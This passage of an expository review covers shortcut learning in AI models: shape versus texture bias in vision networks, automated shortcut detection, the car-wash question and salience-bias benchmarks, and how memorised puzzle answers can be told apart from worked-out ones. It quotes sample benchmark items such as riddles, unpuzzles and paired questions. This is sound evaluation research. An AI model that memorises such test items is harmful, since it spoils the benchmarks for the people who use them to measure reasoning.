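The networks could also recognise the clinic, the make of the X-ray machine, and the patient's sex and race, all of which may correlate with diet. They probably relied on such correlations, since a knee has no plausible way to record what a patient ate. A researcher with a more plausible question, such as whether a knee will need surgery, could get a similar score in the same way and mistake it for a medical discovery.

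### Shape and texture

Surface texture is another salient feature in photographs of everyday objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), an earlier paper led by Geirhos, proposed that image networks rely more on texture than on an object's overall shape. The networks were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply small filters across an image. They were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

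The researchers made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, did so 22% of the time.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that these networks rely mainly on texture. Testing a network on a picture with conflicting features shows only which feature determines its answer, not how much it relies on each one. So the researchers removed shape, texture or colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. The networks relied mainly on local shape (small pieces of outline) and less on texture.

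*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* compares models for everyday photographs, satellite images and medical scans, and finds that each type prioritises different features. Texture can be the right feature to use, since it may well be what distinguishes a forest from a field in a satellite image.

The two results are compatible if networks are good at recognizing small details of any kind but poor at putting them together. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested this on more than 200 networks of many designs in a study published in *iScience* on 17 September 2026. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, some became patches of texture with no outline, and some were filled with many small copies of an object,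 which kept its details but destroyed the overall outline.

Every network did worse than people when the silhouette was the only clue, and none matched the human pattern of results across all the conditions. The study is strong evidence of a widespread difference between networks and people, but weaker evidence of a shortcut, because a network that recognises silhouettes poorly might still use the whole shape when a normal photograph provides it.

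Other recent experiments also suggest that the difficulty lies in recognising the whole. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, May 2026) tested people and five leading networks on pictures that gave an object's outline the texture of something else, without shading to suggest depth. The networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so they found neither in more than a third. People identified the shape in 87% of trials. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers told people, but not the networks, which feature to name. Still, 87% is well above the networks' combined 62% for shape and texture.

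For *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, researchers broke the outlines of objects into disconnected fragments. According to Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, the experiment tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. People's accuracy ranged from roughly 20% to 80%, while most networks stayed near chance, about 8%. The exceptions were models trained on very large image collections.

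*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a sensitivity test in which each pair of pictures arranges the same local pieces to show two different objects. A model scores only if it recognises both objects, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Results varied widely among the 86 models tested, and some recent models that had learned from captions or unlabelled images did best.

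Researchers disagree about the cause. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the design of convolutional networks and argues that more data will not fix the problem. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, attributes a similar view to the *iScience* paper, but also reports that the paper's leading explanation is training on large sets of photographs. These explanations are hard to separate by comparing existing networks, because the networks differ in both design and training.

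*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the effect of changing only how networks are trained. The training pictures started out blurred and faint, then changed in the way a child's vision develops. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow shape when a network chooses either shape or texture. One version of the training raised shape bias to 0.70 and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary pictures. Another raised it to 0.83, close to the human range, but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

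This is evidence that training can change the preference. It doesn't show that the networks use whole shapes as people do, because they could also classify these pictures by shape using local pieces of the outline.

Results from vision-language models, which learn from both images and text, also weaken any general claim about machine vision. Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) covered large parts of objects in natural photographs. Most models trained only on images did much worse as more of the object was covered, and tended to give the same few answers whatever the picture showed. The vision-language models did better than people on the most heavily covered pictures. However, a covered photograph still contains texture and background, so recognising one is a different ability from recognising a silhouette.

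### Finding shortcuts automatically

Most of these tests begin with a person who suspects a particular shortcut. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, is a program that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers without such a hint. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that is either true or false of a text, such as "the second sentence contains a negation".
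2. The program runs this code on the training data and keeps the patterns that clearly go with a label. It confirms each one on examples it has not yet used.
3. It then looks at examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. A classifier that relies on the pattern will too often give these examples the label that usually goes with it.
4. One language model, GPT-4o, rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right answer, and another, Qwen3-32B, checks the result.

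The last step is an invariance test. If *y* is the label that usually goes with the pattern, the program calculates

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

and averages it over many examples. A clearly negative average means that removing the pattern made the classifier less inclined to answer *y*, although the right answer was the same.

On MNLI, the program selected ten patterns, including several forms of word overlap and the use of negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it multiplies the odds of a contradiction label by ten. Even a very strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a model uses it.

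On film reviews, the program found many words that correlated with the verdict but none that passed the last step. Ravuru and Srivastava had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. BERT may still use these words. If an edit removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive, other wording has to express the praise, and BERT can respond to it in the same way.

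The program also can't find shortcuts that can't be written as a simple line of code, such as a general topic or style. It has no sensitivity test, so a classifier that gave the same answer to every text would show no reliance on any pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers that developers use to test automatic graders. The program found correlations with length, headings and apologetic refusals. These are only candidate shortcuts, because the researchers didn't test a grader on this dataset.

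### What else an edit changes

The main objection to all these tests is that an edit may change more than intended. If it also changes the right answer, a label flip may be correct. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the edited texts and found that 94 had kept their label. They also acknowledge that no edit can hold everything else fixed. When several suspected patterns occurred in the same example, the program usually removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate each one's importance.

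Edits can also introduce patterns of their own. In the film review experiment, the older network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on edited reviews but 62.5% on original ones. It had evidently learned something about how people edit reviews as well as how they express opinions.

The usual complaint about altered images is that they look unnatural. Kayyam argues that much of the disagreement about shape and texture comes from test pictures that show impossible scenes or still contain traces of the feature that researchers meant to remove. A picture of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and a network trained on photographs has never had to classify one. The birds in the waterbirds test have cut edges, and their lighting may not match the background.

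Researchers can measure this problem with a control edit, which disturbs the picture equally but leaves the suspected feature alone. Pfungst did the equivalent by leaving the blinders on Hans in both sets of trials. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs, some of the same category and some of a random one. Accuracy was lower with the random backgrounds, and cut edges can't explain the difference because both sets had them.

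In a hypothetical example, a classifier recognises 95% of cows in the original photographs, 88% of the same cows pasted onto different grass, and 70% of them pasted onto sand. Pasting accounts for 7 of the 25 points lost, and the change from grass to sand accounts for the other 18. Without the grass-to-grass control, a critic could attribute the whole loss to bad editing.

Unedited photographs from a new place avoid artificial edges, but they differ from the originals in many ways at once, as the camera-trap photographs did. The COVID-19 study is more convincing because DeGrave and colleagues tested both unedited and edited scans. The classifier failed in realistic use, on scans from other hospitals, and exchanging the letters on scans identified one of the features responsible.

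## When a salient cue overrides an unstated condition

In February 2026 a Mastodon user posted a question for chat assistants: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

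The short distance is the salient feature, and it is a good guide in most questions about walking or driving. The structural feature is that the car has to make the trip too. This requirement is unstated, so a reader has to infer it from the purpose of the trip.

### The test of 53 models

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question in February 2026 with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Only 11 chose "drive" on the first attempt. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times.

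| Right answers in ten attempts | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

That makes 106 right answers in 530 attempts, or 20%. The usual reason for "walk" was that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel.

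A polling company, Rapidata, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% of them said "drive". Only seven of the models did better. Some of the people who said "walk" were probably careless, but if everyone else knew the answer, 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to produce this result. Many people probably do miss the point.

Some of the right answers came with bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the single attempt, with the argument that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten later attempts, it gave the same argument but answered "walk". Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was right ten times out of ten, while the more advanced Gemini 2.5 Pro was right four times. Flash Lite may have taken account of where the car had to be, or it may just tend to recommend driving.

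### Why a right answer is ambiguous

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by asking a second question, in which the person wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The car can stay at home, so walking makes sense. The two questions together have four possible outcomes.

| Answer when the car needs washing | Answer when buying a gift card | What the pair shows |
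|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer follows the condition |
| Drive | Drive | The model applies the condition where it doesn't hold |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the condition |
| Walk | Drive | The answers are the wrong way round |

The original question alone can't distinguish the first two rows. The original and edited questions together test sensitivity, because the edit changes the right answer.

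Li and colleagues measure the result by selectivity. Let $p_{\text{active}}$ be the probability that the model chooses to drive when the condition applies, and $p_{\text{removed}}$ the probability that it does so when the condition is gone. Then

$$S = p_{\text{active}} - p_{\text{removed}}$$

A model that always answers "drive" scores 100% on the original question. It also answers "drive" every time someone wants a gift card, so its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. A model that always answers "walk" also has a selectivity of 0, and a model that always answers both questions correctly has a selectivity of 1.

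Now take a model that says "drive" 90% of the time when the car needs washing and 30% of the time for the gift card. Its selectivity is 0.6. Its average accuracy over the two questions is (1 + S)/2, or 80%, so the 90% on the original question overstates its ability by 10 points. In general, the overstatement is

$$p_{\text{active}} - \frac{1+S}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p_{\text{removed}} - (1 - p_{\text{active}})\,\big]$$

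which is half the difference between the rate of needless driving (30% here) and the rate of missed conditions (10%). A test made up only of questions like the original will therefore flatter any model that errs mostly on the side of caution.

### Varying the distance

To see how the distance and the condition combine, Li and colleagues calculated the probability that seven models with public weights gave to each answer. Their score is

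$$s = \ln\frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})}$$

so a positive number favours walking. They computed it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to a car wash and trips to a coffee shop. For coffee the score ought to fall as the distance grows. For the car wash it ought to be negative throughout, and if the condition alone settled the answer, the curve would be flat.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average gap between the curves | Shortest tested distance at which the model drives to the car wash |
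|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 2.5 | 10 m |

In all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance much as the coffee curve did, with a correlation between 0.80 and 0.97. The condition lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount. In six models this was too little to change the answer at short range, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, even though the car has to be at the car wash at any distance.

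GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favoured driving at every distance, but the strength of its preference also varied with distance. It only mildly preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away, at odds of about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to change the answer. In Wunderlich's test, which used different wording and let the model write out a reason, it answered "drive" once in ten attempts.

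The gap between the curves was a little less steady than "roughly constant" suggests. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres, nearly twice the average. A correlation doesn't measure this difference, because two curves can fall together while one is much steeper. A model with some grasp of the condition could also produce a sloped curve. Someone who thought there was a small chance that the car was already at the car wash might reasonably favour driving more strongly as the distance grew. That could explain GPT-OSS-120B's curve, but probably not the six that favoured walking.

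The pattern recurred when the errand was filling the tank or replacing a flat tyre. The tyre question is poor, though, because Li and colleagues count "drive" as the right answer but elsewhere use driving on a flat tyre as an example of something that can't sensibly be done.

### Five kinds of hidden condition

Li and colleagues also wrote a benchmark of 500 questions and tested 14 models on it. The salient cue in a question may be a short distance, a low price, a quick method or a name that sounds right. The table gives the average accuracy on the 142 basic questions where a hidden condition applies.

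| Hidden condition | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Something has to be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The method has to be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| A precondition has to hold | A car needs sound tyres | 93.3% |
| The place has to offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| The time or the order of steps has to be right | The shop is closed | 81.7% |

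The fault is therefore much worse for questions like the original than for hidden conditions in general. It also depends on how prominent the cue is. Li and colleagues wrote versions of 19 scenarios with strong, medium and weak cues. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

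On 141 questions rewritten to remove the condition, average accuracy was 73.9%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score when the condition applied (70.6%) and almost the highest when it didn't (87.2%), as we would expect if it tended to choose the easy option whether or not the condition applied. But the rewritten questions differed from the originals by ten words on average, so something other than the condition could have changed the answers.

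### One hundred matched pairs

For a cleaner comparison, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, which contains 100 pairs of questions that differ by as little as one word. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible answer, because a person can carry a lamp. Five people judged each question, and a pair normally qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each. In July 2026, ten models answered every question seven times, choosing between two options.

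| | Chose the demanding option when the condition applied | Chose it when the condition was gone | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
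| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better than the raters, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The raters also had an advantage, because Li and colleagues kept only the questions on which the raters had largely agreed.

All ten models applied a condition needlessly more often than they missed one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it ranked fourth on selectivity. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as a remark about the colour of the couch, lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, so the models were not simply reacting to any change in the text.

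One kind of error has worse consequences than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash still has a dirty car, whereas someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the gift card. Selectivity counts both errors equally because it measures whether the answer follows the condition, not how useful the advice is.

On the 16 pairs where something has to be at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time when the condition applied, compared with at least 92% for every other kind of pair. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right, while GPT-5.4 got 47% right and Llama 4 Scout got 28%. When the question was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time.

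Automatic graders can make the same mistake as the models they grade. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to CORE-100. When its instructions described the hidden condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where that condition no longer applied. When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors in 480 cases.

### Salience bias

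Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call this fault "salience bias", in which prominent but irrelevant details lead a model to overlook what a task requires. Their July 2026 benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests that can't be carried out but include numbers that can prompt a model to start calculating. For example, someone may want to carry water in a slotted spoon, fill a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not supply a plan.

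Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and MiniMax M2.7, the weakest of the 12 models, passed 8.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which led on the matched pairs, passed only 14.4%. This must be partly because CORE-100 includes the right answer as one of two options, while on SaliTrap the model has to object unprompted. Wu and colleagues also selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the scores don't estimate how often people would meet this problem in everyday use.

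Models failed more often on requests that contained more numbers. The numbers may have distracted them, but the requests may also have differed in other ways. Li and colleagues' three versions of the same scenario are better evidence that a stronger cue does more harm.

In many responses the model mentioned the problem and then helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of cases. Wu and colleagues took such responses from four models and asked the models again, either revealing the problem or asking about the fact without the task. More than 90% of the new responses passed. They conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but the way a task is presented suppresses it.

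That is convincing for these cases but hardly surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem once. The test left out the responses that never mentioned it, which were 29% to 60% of all responses, depending on the model. SaliTrap also has no matching requests that can be carried out, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

### Changing the prompt

If the knowledge is in the model, a better prompt might bring it out. Jo tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026 with a question about a car wash 100 metres away, asked 20 times under each set of instructions.

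| Instructions before the question | Said "drive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Expert role, plus facts about the user, including that the car is parked at home | 6 of 20 |
| Expert role, plus setting out the situation, task, action and result in turn | 17 of 20 |
| Expert role, the four steps and the facts | 19 of 20 |
| All of these, plus further background | 20 of 20 |

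Having to state the task seems to have made the difference. With the four steps alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes, and as getting the person there in the three failures.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, published less than two weeks later, Jo (2026) tried the four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which said "drive" in all 100 attempts. Jo then put the same steps inside the much longer instructions of a program that coaches people for job interviews. The model was right in 0 of 20 attempts with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One response first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and correctly explained that the car had to be there.

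Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to answer before it had reasoned. This is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and added dozens of other rules, and Jo did not test these separately.

Neither experiment included a gift card question, so neither shows whether the successful prompts made the model take the car into account or just made it more likely to answer "drive". The model's comments on the task suggest it took the car into account. Li and colleagues tested similar prompts on matched pairs with four other models and found little benefit. Only one of the 12 comparisons they had planned in advance showed a clear improvement. In that comparison, DeepSeek R1's selectivity rose by 0.041 when it had to break the goal into steps.

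Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first left its accuracy almost unchanged when a condition applied, but made it apply unnecessary conditions 5 points more often. The same prompt had seemed to help on the 500-question benchmark, where the share of questions GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. Asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely because it applied unnecessary conditions more often.

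### Is it a fair question?

People rarely ask whether to walk or drive unless both are possible, so a cooperative listener might suppose that the car is already at the car wash. The question does not rule this out, and if it were true, Claude Opus 4.5's advice to walk there and then drive the car through the wash would make sense.

Jo's results count against this as a general explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended walking even when told that the car was in the driveway at home. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model nearly always corrected itself. But that question is a strong hint, so the correction shows only that the model could use the fact once someone had pointed to it.

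More than a quarter of people also gave the wrong answer, so the question is a poor way to tell people from machines. But knowing that people make the same mistake doesn't help someone who relies on a model's wrong advice.

A more serious complaint is that the results depend on how much a model reasons before answering. In Wunderlich's test, Grok 4.1 was right in 8 of 10 attempts with reasoning and in none without it. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, a reasoning model, also scored zero. The curves from the distance experiment describe only answers given without written reasoning. For the matched pairs, Li and colleagues used each provider's default settings and did not test whether more reasoning would raise selectivity.

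The question's fame also complicates later tests, since newer models may have learned the answer from online discussion. Matched pairs offer some protection, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would probably give the same answer when the errand is to buy the gift card.

### Newer models and SimpleBench

SimpleBench is a broader test of everyday reasoning, with 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. Each question has six options, and a model's score is its average accuracy over five attempts, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The highest scores have risen quickly.

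| Date recorded | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| 11 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| 11 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| 8 September 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
| 8 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| 8 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| 8 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The 2025 figure comes from SimpleBench's own leaderboard, the June figures from Doroshenko, and the September figures from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026). Two of these models have passed the human average of 83.7%.

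That human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, chance could move it about five points either way, so the best models and the average person are effectively tied. SimpleBench reports plain accuracy, so a model that expected a trick in every question could do well on it for the same reason that someone who always drives does well on the car wash question.

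Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions in 136 groups of four variants. In the results Google DeepMind published on 24 November 2026, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. The top five's average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get every variant in a group right every time. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across the models, 73% of the remaining errors were in reading pictures. Only four of the 136 groups test common sense about the physical world, the kind the car wash question requires.

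## Telling a memorised answer from a worked-out one

A model can get a famous question right without working it out, by recalling a memorised answer when the question resembles something in its training data. Editing the question so that the right answer changes, as Li and colleagues did with the gift card, will catch a model that keeps giving the old answer. But a model may also fail because the edited version is hard for it, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model relied on memory.

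### Changing the puzzle and the wording separately

To tell recall from inability, researchers need to independently vary the puzzle (original or altered) and the wording (familiar or new).

| | Familiar wording | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | Recall gives the right answer | The model has to solve it |
| Altered puzzle | Recall gives the wrong answer | The model has to solve it |

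Some invented scores show why the new setting matters.

| Hypothetical model | Original, familiar wording | Altered, familiar wording | Original, new setting | Altered, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls famous puzzles | 95% | 30% | 40% | 90% |
| Finds the altered puzzle hard | 95% | 30% | 95% | 30% |
| Works everything out | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

In familiar wording, the model that recalls puzzles and the model that finds the altered puzzle hard have identical scores. Only the new setting separates them. The harm that recall does to a model can be measured as

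$$\text{cost of familiar wording} = P(\text{right} \mid \text{altered, new setting}) - P(\text{right} \mid \text{altered, familiar wording})$$

This is 60 percentage points for the model that recalls puzzles and zero for the other two. Recall also has a benefit on the original puzzle, where the familiar wording raises that model's score from 40% to 95%, a gain of 55 points.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

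In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) filled three of the four cells. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and turned them into "unpuzzles" by editing each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious.

One of the originals is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If every chameleon were maroon, the purple and yellow counts would both be 0, and so would their difference. That difference starts at 2, so it can't reach 0 in steps of 3. The other two differences, 2 and 4, can't either, so the answer is no.

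The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. In the new setting, 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans convert one another in the same way.

All ten models that answered the 97 pairs did worse on the easy versions. The drop ranged from 13.4 points for OpenAI's o3 to 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which fell from 79.4% to 17.5%. The table shows accuracy on the 64 puzzles that also had a version in a new setting.

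| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle, familiar wording | Unpuzzle, new setting | Cost of familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% | 9 |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% | 8 |
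| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 |

Every model scored higher in the new setting, by about 11 points on average. Since the logic is the same, this suggests the models were recalling the original puzzle.

The way Malek and colleagues chose their questions inflates the difference, though. They told the people writing unpuzzles to test each one on large models and try again if the models solved it. For the new setting, they kept a rewritten question only if the model that rewrote it could also solve it.

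Filters like these can produce a gap without any recall. Suppose half of all trivial questions have clear wording and half have confusing wording, and models correctly answer 90% of the clear ones and 30% of the confusing ones. If researchers keep only questions that one model failed, 87.5% of them will be confusing, and another model will get about 38% right. If they keep only questions that a model solved, 75% will be clear, and another model will get 75% right. The real filters may have had a much smaller effect, but the average gap to explain is only 11 points.

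The models' written solutions are better evidence. In a problem by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. People have to say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is "bank teller", because adding a condition can't make a description more probable. In the unpuzzle, the description includes the fact that Linda is active in the movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. OpenAI's o1 wrongly chose "bank teller" and gave the textbook explanation for the original problem.

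On 22 of the 97 unpuzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. GPT-4o did so on 31 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40. Difficulty alone would be unlikely to make a model produce the solution to a different question. The filter raises the counts, but it can't explain where the solutions came from.

Malek and colleagues show how much recall hurts performance, but they did not put the original puzzles in a new setting. Their results therefore don't show how much recall helps, or how much of DeepSeek R1's 80% score on the originals, if any, came from memory.

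### The Riddle Riddle

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, compared models with people on 30 pairs of riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the reader only has to count the days.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation. One hundred adults at Princeton University answered six questions each on paper. The researchers accepted any answer that made logical sense, even if it was not the one they had in mind.

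| | Original riddles | Altered twins | Originals completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
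| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

All nine models did worse on the altered versions than on the originals, while people did much better. In 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered versions, the answer assumed a trick that wasn't there.

People who read the same words mostly weren't misled. The models' mistake is still understandable, because asking how something ordinary is possible suggests a trick.

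But people had an advantage here. Their scores on the originals suggest that many of them didn't know the riddles, and the researchers excluded the few trials in which someone reported knowing one. Someone who has never heard the original cowboy riddle has no memorised answer to recall when the cowboy leaves on Monday in the altered version. A fairer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart.

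The study has no versions in a new setting, so it can't separate recall from inability as the two-way design does. But inability probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because the altered questions are so easy. One asks how an egg can still be in a basket of six after five people have each taken one.

A more important limit is that none of the models used extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. It is unclear whether this would help. In the unpuzzle results, o3 and DeepSeek R1, which both reason at length, scored best on the trivial versions in familiar wording. But Gemini 2.0 Flash got 53% of those right, compared with 36% for its Thinking version.

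### Asking a model to complete the text

The last column of the riddle table comes from a direct test of memory. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot, because 20% often left it unclear which riddle the words came from, and with 60%, much of what remained was a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model could guess. They counted a completion as almost word for word if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words it shared with the real ending.

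The models that completed more riddles also solved more of the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The correlation alone is weak evidence of recall, because a stronger model might be better at both memorising and reasoning.

The altered twins provide a better check. The researchers related accuracy on each question to how closely the model had reproduced the original riddle, while allowing for differences in average accuracy between models and between riddles. A one-standard-deviation increase in closeness multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving its twin by 0.76. The second effect would lower a model's accuracy on the twins from 50% to about 43%. General ability should help with both versions, so it can't easily explain these opposite effects.

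Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but solved 86.0% of the twins, compared with 34.6% for Claude. A model can therefore have memorised a riddle and still solve a changed version of it.

The test can also miss memorised answers. A model may have memorised that Friday is the horse but not the riddle's exact wording. Qwen3.5, for example, paraphrased many of the riddles closely but reproduced only one almost word for word.

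### Other ways of altering a problem

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved almost all the originals, but o3, which did best on the altered versions, got only 59.7% of those right. Some of these failures may have nothing to do with memorisation, because not all the altered versions are easy. In one, a dog crosses a river in heavy rain on a hot day without getting its fur wet, and the answer is apparently that the dog is bald.

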